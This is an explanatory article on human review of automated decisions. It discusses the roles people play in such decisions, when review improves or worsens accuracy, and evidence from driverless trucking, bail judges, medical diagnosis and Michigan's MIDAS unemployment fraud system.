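# Human review in automated decisions: oversight that improves results and human presence kept for other reasons

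## What a person in an automated decision is there to do

Human review of automated decisions means giving a person some part in a decision that a computer system could make alone. The person may check a welfare agency's fraud alerts, sign a diagnosis that an algorithm proposed, or sit in the cab of a self-driving truck. Laws, employers and professional bodies often require such a person, usually on the grounds that people catch mistakes. But people also take part for reasons that have little to do with mistakes, and someone well placed for one purpose may be useless for another.

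In spring 2025 Aurora Innovation, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Less than three weeks later it put somebody back. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025), Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that PACCAR, which builds the trucks, had asked for a person in the driver's seat "because of certain prototype parts" in the vehicle. Urmson was confident that safety did not require one. He wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that the software would still do all the driving, including pulling over if there was a problem. Yet Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to intervene if needed. PACCAR declined to comment, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer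 behind the wheel again* (2025).

If the observer had working controls and permission to use them, they could correct the software's errors or take over when a part failed. If Urmson's sentence was literally true, the observer could do neither and was there for another reason, perhaps to reassure a supplier or to give people someone to hold responsible after a crash. Another possible reason is to keep a driver employed. Nothing suggests that this was PACCAR's reason, but it matters a good deal elsewhere in the industry. The California Teamsters union, which is suing the state over its self-driving truck rules, says the rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*).

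The companies have since taken different approaches. Aurora's newer trucks need nobody in the cab, though a roadside repair specialist sometimes rides in the back seat, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Aurora says this employee is not an observer, but a motorist in the next lane could not tell the specialist from an observer or a driver. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that PACCAR's chief executive said the same month that the company does not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. Kodiak, a rival, carries a safety observer on the same Dallas–Houston road and intends to remove that person by the end of 2026. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), Kodiak argues that its trucks complete the run without the observer taking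 control. This is evidence only if the observer could have taken control.

### Gates and switches

The reason for including a person is easier to identify once their place in the process is clear. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles by their causal effect on the decision. When a human is in the loop, the system's decision cannot take effect until that person contributes something. When a human is on the loop, the decision takes effect by default, but the person can stop or change it.

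If the person falls asleep, everything stops at a gate but goes ahead at a switch. An older engineering scale of "levels of automation" puts the two at adjacent levels, with the computer acting if a human approves at the first and acting unless a human vetoes within a limited time at the second. Baum and Laux think this obscures a difference in kind by presenting it as one more step.

A driver can be both a gate and a switch in the same car. If the car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, the driver is a gate for lane changes. If it reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, the driver is a switch for routing. The driver is neither when the car brakes in an emergency, because the braking is over before anyone could react. The driver may be able to set the brakes' sensitivity in advance, and an engineer may read the logs a week later. Baum and Laux count both activities as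 ways of being on the loop, though neither lets anyone stop a decision under way.

A gate, which lets no case through until a person acts, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because it guarantees only that somebody acted. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without reading, is necessary to the process but catches nothing. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor the system and placed to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. The clerk does not meet this definition, but a trained operator with a stop button can, even though the system can run without the operator's attention.

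Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as an on-the-loop role, so a person at a gate who also oversees holds two positions. This distinction seems mostly a matter of labeling, since a reviewer who reads the file and refuses a bad decision has prevented harm, whatever the position is called. Even without the definition, a compulsory signature is not evidence of judgment. Nominal presence is the extreme case, in which a person is formally included in a decision but has no practical effect on its result.

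An operator who watches a thousand good decisions and changes none of them may still be overseeing well, provided they would have resisted a bad one. However, the log of interventions would look the same if the operator had not been paying attention.

Aurora's observer is hard to place in this scheme. The truck steered and braked without the observer, who was therefore at most a switch, and not even that if the observer wasn't allowed to use the controls. But PACCAR wanted someone in the seat before the truck drove, so the observer was a sort of gate for the decision to depart, and sitting down was enough to open it. Baum and Laux accept that a person's role depends on which process is being considered.

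### Nine roles

A person's position in an automated decision does not determine what they are supposed to achieve. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine purposes, or roles, and call the list illustrative. They use "human in the loop" for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, so their roles cover both gates and switches.

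Two of the nine roles aim directly at better results. In the corrective role, a person checks the machine's output to change it when it is wrong. The output may be plainly mistaken. Without human involvement, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, send questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and begin taking wages and tax refunds from those who did not answer. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the accusation. The two sets of cases may have differed, and 44 percent is still very high. In other cases, the output is sound in general but wrong for the individual. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The output may also reflect a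 bias, as when facial recognition misidentifies Black women more often than white men.

A person in the resilience role limits the damage when the system breaks down. For example, a pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive, or a plant operator hits the emergency stop.

Several other roles concern how a decision treats people, and would make sense even if the machine never erred. In the justificatory role, a person gives reasons for the decision, such as telling a prisoner why parole was denied. In the dignitary role, a person's involvement shows respect for those affected. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a judge should perhaps keep a central part in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, whereas dignity does not require a human decision before a defence system shoots down an incoming missile. In the accountability role, a person is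 responsible for the outcome. A physician who uses advisory software, for example, keeps both authority over treatment and responsibility for it. Someone who has the responsibility without the authority may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they could hardly have prevented.

In the friction role, a person is there to slow the process down. For example, a regulator worried about high-frequency trading could require a person to approve each trade. The job-protection role, which Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body" role, keeps a person in place mainly to preserve the job. A rule might, for instance, require truckers to stay in trucks that can drive themselves. This role benefits the person in the process rather than the people the process affects.

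One role that is easy to overlook is the stand-in, whose presence serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. An agency with an unpopular algorithm can appoint an officer to sign its outputs and then point to the officer. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of the people now in automated decisions are there for this reason, and compare them to ceremonial royalty. A stand-in may also do useful work, but the role can do harm. The policy scholar Ben Green, whom they cite, argues that requiring human oversight often legitimises governments' use of faulty algorithms without fixing the faults.

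In the interface role, a person connects the system to its users. A tax adviser enters a client's circumstances into specialised software, suggests alternatives where the program offers a choice, and explains the result in ordinary language. Hiring the adviser may be cheaper than building software that clients could use themselves. The person can affect results through what they enter. For example, a doctor who translates a patient's vague complaint into the wrong medical term will probably get the wrong answer. Crootof and colleagues treat the role as an edge case because the person may have no say in the calculation itself.

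In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser ask whether it matters that a person only *appears* to be involved, a question that both of these roles raise. One of their examples is the motor-vehicle clerk who answers every complaint with "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk takes the blame but can't change anything. A person's presence may make a system easier to use and its results easier to accept. That seems fairly harmless when the applicant knows how little the clerk can do, but much less so when the applicant spends an hour pleading with someone who never had the power to decide.

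### What counts as a better result

Judging a corrective reviewer requires saying which errors matter. The standard terms come from tests that sort cases into "yes" and "no". For software that examines photographs of skin for cancer, a true positive is a cancer that the software flags, and a false positive is a harmless mark that it flags. A false negative is a cancer that it misses, and a true negative is a harmless mark that it does not flag.

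Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show cancer. These figures are invented for the illustration:

| Setting of the software | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Share of all answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about flagging | 40 | 10 | 50 | 900 | 94.0% |
| Quick to flag | 46 | 4 | 120 | 830 | 87.6% |

The second setting finds six more cancers and sends 70 more healthy people for tests. A smaller share of its answers are correct, but most patients would probably call it better, at least if the tests were cheap and safe. Crootof and colleagues note that catching more cases typically means more false alarms, and that the errors often differ in seriousness.

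A reviewer moves cases between these columns by overriding the machine, which means replacing or rejecting its output. An override can turn a false positive into a true negative, but it can also turn a true positive into a false negative, causing a missed cancer. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of whether a reviewer helps. The Michigan figures have a related gap. The 44 percent is the share of accusations that were wrong, so it leaves out any fraud that the process missed.

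### What each role requires

The roles require very different powers. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who gives genuine reasons needs insight into the machine's decision but no power to alter it. A person kept only to absorb liability may not need any power at all. The remaining entries in this table follow from each role's purpose.

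| Role | Aims at better results? | Power to change the result | Insight into the machine | Time | Skill | Is attendance enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Yes | Yes | Useful, to see where it errs | To check the case | In the task itself | No |
| Resilience | Yes, in a failure | Yes: take over or shut down | Its current state | Warning before acting | Working without the machine | No |
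| Justificatory | No | No | Yes | To explain | Explaining | No |
| Dignitary | Not mainly | Disputed | Disputed | To attend to the person | Listening | Disputed |
| Accountability, with real authority | Not mainly | Yes | Yes | To decide | Judgment | No |
| Accountability, blame only | No | No | No | None | None | Yes |
| Stand-in | No | No | No | None | None | Yes |
| Friction | Sometimes | No, only to delay it | No | The delay is the point | Little | No, the process must wait |
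| Job protection ("warm body") | No | No | No | None | None | Yes |
| Interface | Indirectly | No | What goes in, what comes out | To deal with the user | Translating | No |

The dignitary row is uncertain because defenders of the dignitary role disagree about what it requires. On the strong view, a human's involvement is respectful in itself, so being present is nearly enough. On the weaker view, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, respect comes from something the person does, such as hearing an objection or considering unusual circumstances, so the person needs the powers required to do it.

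The person's place in the process also matters. Someone meant to slow decisions down can do so only if each decision needs their approval, because a person with a veto slows nothing down unless they use it. A rule that requires only "a person" can be met by filling any role in the table where being present is enough, and those roles are also the cheapest to staff.

### Several roles at once, and roles in disguise

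A single person often fills several of these roles. A doctor who uses diagnostic software may correct it, explain its findings to the patient and answer for the treatment. These roles can conflict. A driver who chooses the destination and supervises the automated driving both takes part in the operation and oversees it, and Baum and Laux worry that people who help run a process lose the distance they need to judge it. They suggest having an independent person higher in the organisation review patterns across many decisions, and using software to flag where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. They acknowledge that neither measure removes the tension.

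A stated role can also hide another one. People tend to cite error correction because it is the respectable reason for keeping a person involved. Crootof and colleagues observe that arguments for protecting jobs are often presented as arguments about catching mistakes. Both arguments may be true, but presenting one as the other excludes some options from consideration. If mistakes were the only concern, a regulator could require a more accurate machine instead of a person and accept the loss of jobs. Anyone who wants a human kept in place can fairly be asked whether they would drop the demand if the machine made fewer mistakes without one. If they would not, they want the person there for some other reason, which may be a good one, but the argument should then be about that reason.

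Companies have reasons to be vague about what the person is there to do, and few would volunteer that the person at the wheel is there to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues propose that regulators make designers declare what they expect the human to do. Regulators could apply lighter scrutiny when designers defend their answer well, and could impose fines or presume bad faith when designers refuse to answer or answer falsely. Aurora's observer would have been a useful test of this proposal. PACCAR's reported worry about prototype parts suggests a resilience role, which requires the power to take over, but Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle. The two are consistent only if the observer was there to watch the parts and report on them, or had some other role.

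### The error of dividing tasks by strengths

Even someone who has chosen a role clearly can fill it badly by dividing the work according to lists of what people and machines each do better. On these lists, people understand context and handle unusual cases, while machines are fast and treat like cases alike. Engineers call them MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and Crootof and colleagues call lawmakers' reliance on them a trap. The lists describe how people and machines perform separately, not how either behaves when they work together.

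Even if their abilities stay the same, a doctor and a machine can miss fewer or more cancers together than the machine does alone, depending on how they work together. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine misses 10 percent of cancers and a doctor working alone misses 20 percent. If their misses were unrelated and a flag from either were enough, together they would miss only 2 percent (10 percent of 20 percent). But if the doctor sees the machine's answer first and tends to go along with it, a tendency known as automation bias, the pair misses close to 10 percent and the doctor adds very little. If the doctor also dismisses one in twenty of the machine's correct alarms, the pair misses 14.5 percent, which is worse than the machine alone.

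Automation also changes the person's job, often from doing the work to watching a system do it, and people are bad at sustained watching. It is also somewhat circular to ask people to oversee a system that an organisation bought because it outperforms them. Working with the system can change the person's judgment too. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who, after long use of an early-warning system, now sees danger in the system's terms. That clinician can still overrule the system, but has become a less independent check on it than a list of human strengths would suggest.

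Handing control back to people does not necessarily help either. In 2017, the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain distrusted a new navigation system that had proved prone to errors, and ran it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither of two helmsmen saw that the wrong station was steering. The ship seemed to have lost its steering. It hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues attribute the failure to the joint design of people and machine, and a problem of that kind would not have shown up in a list of the strengths and weaknesses of each.

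Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, argues that lawmakers repeat the mistake when they try to protect a value by simply adding or removing a person. In five case studies, from railway safety to robocalls, she finds that such rules tended to backfire. Her more positive example is a 2005 chess tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Two amateurs beat grandmasters and a chess supercomputer to win it because they were better at working with their machines. The advantage of such teams may not have lasted, since Crootof and colleagues write only that they did better "for at least some time". If it didn't, a list of strengths drawn up that year would now be out of date.

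American railway regulation requires the designers of automatic train controls to limit how much information operators must process and to give them adequate warning before they have to act. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what operators actually do.

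## When human review makes decisions more accurate

An organisation that employs a corrective reviewer can test its expectations, as the railways do, with three numbers: the machine's error rate, the catch rate (the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects) and the false override rate (the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes).

### The break-even error rate

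Call the three numbers e, c and f. The errors that the reviewer misses make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the errors that the reviewer introduces make up (1 − e)f, so:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps if this comes to less than e. That happens when the corrections, ec, outnumber the new errors, (1 − e)f, which is the same as saying:

e > f / (c + f)

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of the machine's errors and spoils 3 percent of its correct outputs. That sounds like somebody worth employing. Here is what this person does to 1,000 decisions by machines of different quality, in rounded figures:

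| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 24 | 104 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| 4.8% | 48 | 29 | 29 | 48 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 29 | 37 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3 | 30 | 32 |

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 percent of a machine's errors and wrongly changes 3 percent of its correct decisions. Review then cuts a 10 percent error rate to 6.7 percent but raises a 2 percent error rate to 3.74 percent. It makes decisions more accurate only when the machine's error rate is above 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8 percent.

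The reviewer is equally good in every row, but as the machine improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to change by mistake. A company could test its reviewers, find that they help, improve the software every year, and end up with reviewers who make decisions less accurate, even though they are as careful as before.

If the machine errs in 2 percent of decisions, catching more of its errors would not be enough to make review improve accuracy. A reviewer who caught every error but wrongly overrode 3 percent of the correct decisions would still leave 2.94 percent of decisions wrong. If the reviewer caught 60 percent of the errors, the false override rate would have to fall below about 1.2 percent before review reduced the total number of errors.

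In practice, reviewers' rates of catching errors and of making false overrides change as the machine improves. The errors that remain are probably harder to spot, and people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking (automation bias, which the next section covers). Reviewers who learn that the machine is usually right may also overrule it less often, which lowers the false override rate too. In *Robophobia*, Woods argues that distrust of machines is the more neglected problem. Doctors, for instance, tend to prefer their own intuition to statistical models that reliably outperform them. If that is right, false overrides will be common precisely where the machine is good.

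Telling reviewers to be more or less suspicious may not help much, because the break-even point depends only on the ratio of c to f. If a reviewer becomes more suspicious and both rates double, the break-even point stays the same and only the size of the benefit or damage changes. To move it, the reviewer has to get better at telling the machine's errors from its correct answers.

For yes-or-no decisions, human review reduces the number of errors if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. An organisation that can find out the correct answers in the cases its reviewers changed can therefore tell whether review helped without knowing the machine's overall error rate.

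### When some errors cost more than others

All of this counts every error equally, which is often wrong. The cautious skin-cancer software from the earlier example cleared 910 photographs, of which 10 showed cancer, so about 1.1 percent of its "no" answers were wrong. A reviewer with the same rates as before, checking those 910, would find six of the cancers and send 27 healthy people for tests. This would raise the number of errors from 10 to 31, but few patients would consider the review harmful.

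If an error the reviewer corrects matters L times as much as one the reviewer introduces, the condition becomes e > f / (Lc + f). For example, if a missed cancer is five times as bad as a needless test, the break-even point falls from 4.8 percent to about 1 percent, and the review is barely worth doing.

A false alarm can also be worse than a miss. A reviewer might, for example, look for fraud among benefit claims that the software has passed. If a false accusation is five times as bad as a missed fraud, the break-even point rises to 20 percent. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) builds a weight of this kind into its measure of error. The method can show at which weights the evidence supports leaving a decision to a person, at which it supports the algorithm, and at which it is inconclusive.

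A fair test of human review compares the reviewer with a machine adjusted to strike a similar balance between missed cases and false alarms. In the skin-cancer example, setting the machine to flag more readily found six more cancers but caused 70 more false alarms. The reviewer also found six more, with only 27 more false alarms, which is a better result if the reviewer's salary is ignored. With a false override rate of 8 percent, however, the reviewer would have caused 72 false alarms, and the hospital could have done slightly better by changing the setting.

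### Reviewing only some cases

Because the break-even point applies to any group of cases, people can review some cases and leave the rest to the machine. This selective review usually covers the cases where the machine is least reliable.

The machine in the earlier example is wrong 2 percent of the time, so it makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. If it can flag the 1,000 cases in which its confidence is lowest, and 12 percent of its answers in those cases are wrong, the flagged cases contain 120 of the 200 errors. A reviewer who sees only those cases corrects 72 errors and introduces about 26, which leaves about 154 and lowers the error rate to about 1.5 percent. If the same person reviewed all 10,000 cases, there would be 374 errors and ten times as much work.

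This depends on the machine flagging answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it flagged a random tenth of its answers, only 2 percent of them would be wrong, and review would raise the overall error rate to about 2.2 percent. The reviewer may also do worse than usual on flagged cases, since a photograph too blurred for the software may be too blurred for a dermatologist. Review can still help here if that happens. With the false override rate still at 3 percent, it reduces errors as long as the reviewer catches more than 22 percent of those in the flagged cases.

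The other 80 errors are among the 9,000 cases that the machine decided with high confidence, which nobody reviews under this arrangement. An organisation would have to check a random sample of those cases now and then to find out whether the number of errors had risen, for example from 80 to 300.

Flagging cases by the machine's confidence also leaves out what the person is good at. Researchers on "learning to defer" try to fix this by training a system to estimate, for each kind of case, whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right. Suppose the software is wrong on 10 percent of blurred photographs and the dermatologist on 15 percent. The software should keep those cases, even though its confidence is low. If the software is wrong on only 4 percent of moles that have changed over time, but a dermatologist with the patient's old records is wrong on 1 percent, the dermatologist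 should get those cases. This approach requires records of how people performed on each kind of case.

Ben-Michael and colleagues derive a related rule for courts, designed to favour the judge. It assigns a class of cases to the algorithm only if the algorithm would do better than the judge even under the least favourable assumptions that fit the data. They also derive a rule for the less drastic choice of whether to show the judge the algorithm's recommendation.

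### Where a second opinion gets its value

A reviewer can correct a machine's error only by reaching a different answer. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe why a judge and an algorithm might disagree. The algorithm uses recorded facts such as age, charges and past convictions. The judge has those facts as well as information missing from the database, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also exposed to much noise, including the defendant's demeanour and the judge's own fatigue.

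Unrecorded facts that predict the outcome should help a judge catch a larger share of the machine's errors, because they help identify the cases it got wrong. Irrelevant details also lead the judge to disagree with the machine, but for reasons that have little to do with whether it is wrong. If the machine is usually right, most of those disagreements will be false overrides. The judge's access to extra information is therefore a reason for human review only if the judge can tell which of it matters.

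A reviewer with no extra information can still help by making different mistakes from the machine. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than people or AI systems alone because their errors tended to cancel out. However, that method combines separate diagnoses, while a reviewer usually sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion.

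Seeing an algorithm's recommendation before deciding can change a reviewer's decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The judges may not have been persuaded by the recommendations. Albright thinks the results fit a change in the personal risk of making a decision, presumably because a judge who followed the advice would face less blame if the defendant then committed a crime. Either way, the judges' decisions were no longer independent of the algorithm.

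### What happens when people and AI decide together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

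For review, the average matters less than whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so this is largely evidence about what happens when people can overrule a machine, and it is not encouraging for the many organisations whose machines outperform their staff.

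One experiment in the collection used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each of these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was 27 percent on both tasks, so the difference came from how people used its answers. To bring errors down to 10 percent on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed more than 5 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That seems plausible, though the experiment did not test it.

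The newer evidence looks much like the old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. There had been some reason to think this loss might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, notes that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

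Only 171 of those effects came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so most of this literature cannot show whether the person improved on the AI's results. The results also vary greatly between studies, and only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage of the automated process. Still, two largely separate bodies of research now point to the same conclusion.

In the newer analysis, results were also better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which offers some support for dividing the work. In 2024 only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that the new figures show only a correlation. Selective review is also slightly different, because it gives people different cases rather than different parts of a task.

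The form of the collaboration seems to matter too. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then while talking with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama 39 percent. Conversation raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, and people with GPT-4o did better than the model alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

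Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older data from 1,621 people who had received an AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The gains came almost entirely from deferring to the AI when it was right.

Most human review looks more like the second arrangement. A caseworker receives a score or a recommendation, perhaps with a few reasons, and accepts or rejects it. If the advice makes people less accurate on the cases where the machine is wrong, reviewers will catch fewer of its errors than their unaided accuracy would suggest, and an organisation can't estimate how many they will catch by testing its staff without the machine.

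### Judges who overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines decisions by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. These judges had plenty of practice, unlike laboratory volunteers, who have little at stake and often little skill. They received a report on each defendant with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain, which they were free to ignore. By law, they were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before the case ended. This gave them a single aim that researchers could measure.

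A judge might overrule the algorithm because they prefer to release more people, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake. To control for this preference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 percent it ranked as safest. Any remaining difference in misconduct comes from which defendants were released.

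Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use how defendants released by more lenient judges behaved to estimate what those jailed by stricter judges would have done.

One study found that judges' overrides of an algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent chose their overrides no better than chance. But the other 10 percent made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm.

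The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked much the same in the data. As far as Angelova and colleagues could tell, they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to weak predictors like an out-of-state address, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which are strong predictors. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

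In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. This evidence is more tentative because there were only 62 judges, and the better group must have been very small. But it fits the earlier point that extra information helped the few judges who could separate it from noise and hurt the rest.

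The differences between judges also make the average a poor basis for policy. Letting every judge overrule the algorithm would keep many bad overrides, but banning overrides would lose the good ones too. A court could in principle measure its judges and give more discretion to those who use it well. I doubt many judges would welcome that, and it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that every defendant is entitled to the same kind of hearing.

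Ben-Michael and colleagues found a different result in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, using interim data on 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly selected group of these cases. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change how often the decision was wrong. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting both missed court dates and new violent crime.

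The two studies are less contradictory than they look. The Wisconsin comparison takes the tool's threshold as given, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to match each judge. In the Wisconsin cases where the judge did not see the tool's advice, the tool would have required cash bail in 36.5 percent, while the judge required it in 25.2 percent. Much of the tool's disadvantage came from recommending bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A tool can rank defendants quite well and still make poor recommendations because its threshold is wrong. In that case, moving the threshold might help as much as adding a reviewer.

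### Whether reviewers remove bias or add it

Many people who would trust a machine with the average case still want a person to catch its biases. This works only if the reviewer's overrides favour the people the machine is biased against, but the overrides may instead put those people at a further disadvantage.

Virginia gives its sentencing judges a risk score intended to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found judges tended to give married or employed defendants lighter sentences than the tool recommended, and Black defendants longer ones. This is at least consistent with judges adding their own bias, but judges may legitimately consider things other than risk, so it is harder to call any particular departure a mistake.

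In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, described in the same review, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm itself. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effects differed by race among high-risk defendants. In the Wisconsin trial, there was no effect, regardless of race or gender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that few of the studies are of high quality.

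In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm. That requirement seems right, but his general pessimism goes a little too far, given the people who classified birds and the best tenth of the bail judges. Still, those are exceptions that an agency would have to find, and a rule that only requires "human oversight" gives it no reason to look for them.

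### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment system, MIDAS, had an error rate of 93 percent without a human and 44 percent with one. The two figures are not comparable, so the difference is weaker evidence for review than it seems.

The 93 percent figure comes from an early check, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported when the state had examined only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, the state had found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases. The final count appeared in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state reversed 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated findings and 44 percent of 22,589 findings that the computer had started and then referred to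 an investigator. Both figures leave out cases that people had already appealed.

The gap between 85 and 44 percent is still large, but nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. The cases that the system referred to them may already have been different, perhaps because somebody had replied to a letter or an employer had supplied records. If the two groups had started out alike, the investigators would have had to throw out at least 86 percent of the wrong accusations, a remarkably high share, to bring the error rate down from 85 percent to 44.

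It is especially hard to believe given how the staff worked. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that staff could decide cases with the same "logic trees" as the computer, and that those rules required a finding of fraud whenever somebody failed to answer a questionnaire in time. A person who applies the same rules to the same data as the computer will make the same mistakes. The only proof that a human had taken part was that a staff member had edited the file.

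Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows how limited an examiner's involvement could be. An examiner opened a fraud file on her, and the system posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not reply, and a year later the agency, using MIDAS, found that she had committed fraud. It demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. An agency witness testified that examiners had been involved in the finding. Another witness said the same about another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the record showed that the system had moved her case through its final stages automatically, within seconds and at night.

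A reversal also does not always mean that the reviewer made an error. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for the agency's reversals through May of that year in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter to show that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, a practice that the federal Department of Labor later disallowed. The staff had followed a bad policy, and reading each file more carefully would have helped only if they had been free to reject that policy. In another 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which suggests that phoning claimants might have caught more errors than reviewing their files again.

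According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. MIDAS could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake on a form. An investigator who could speak to claimants had an advantage on that question, and this probably explains some of the gap. To find out how much, the state would have had to send a random sample of the computer's accusations to investigators and compare the results with the rest. Instead, it stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and gave all fraud decisions to trained staff, who were told to contact the claimant or employer when they needed more information.

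## Why review turns into routine approval, and how to prevent it

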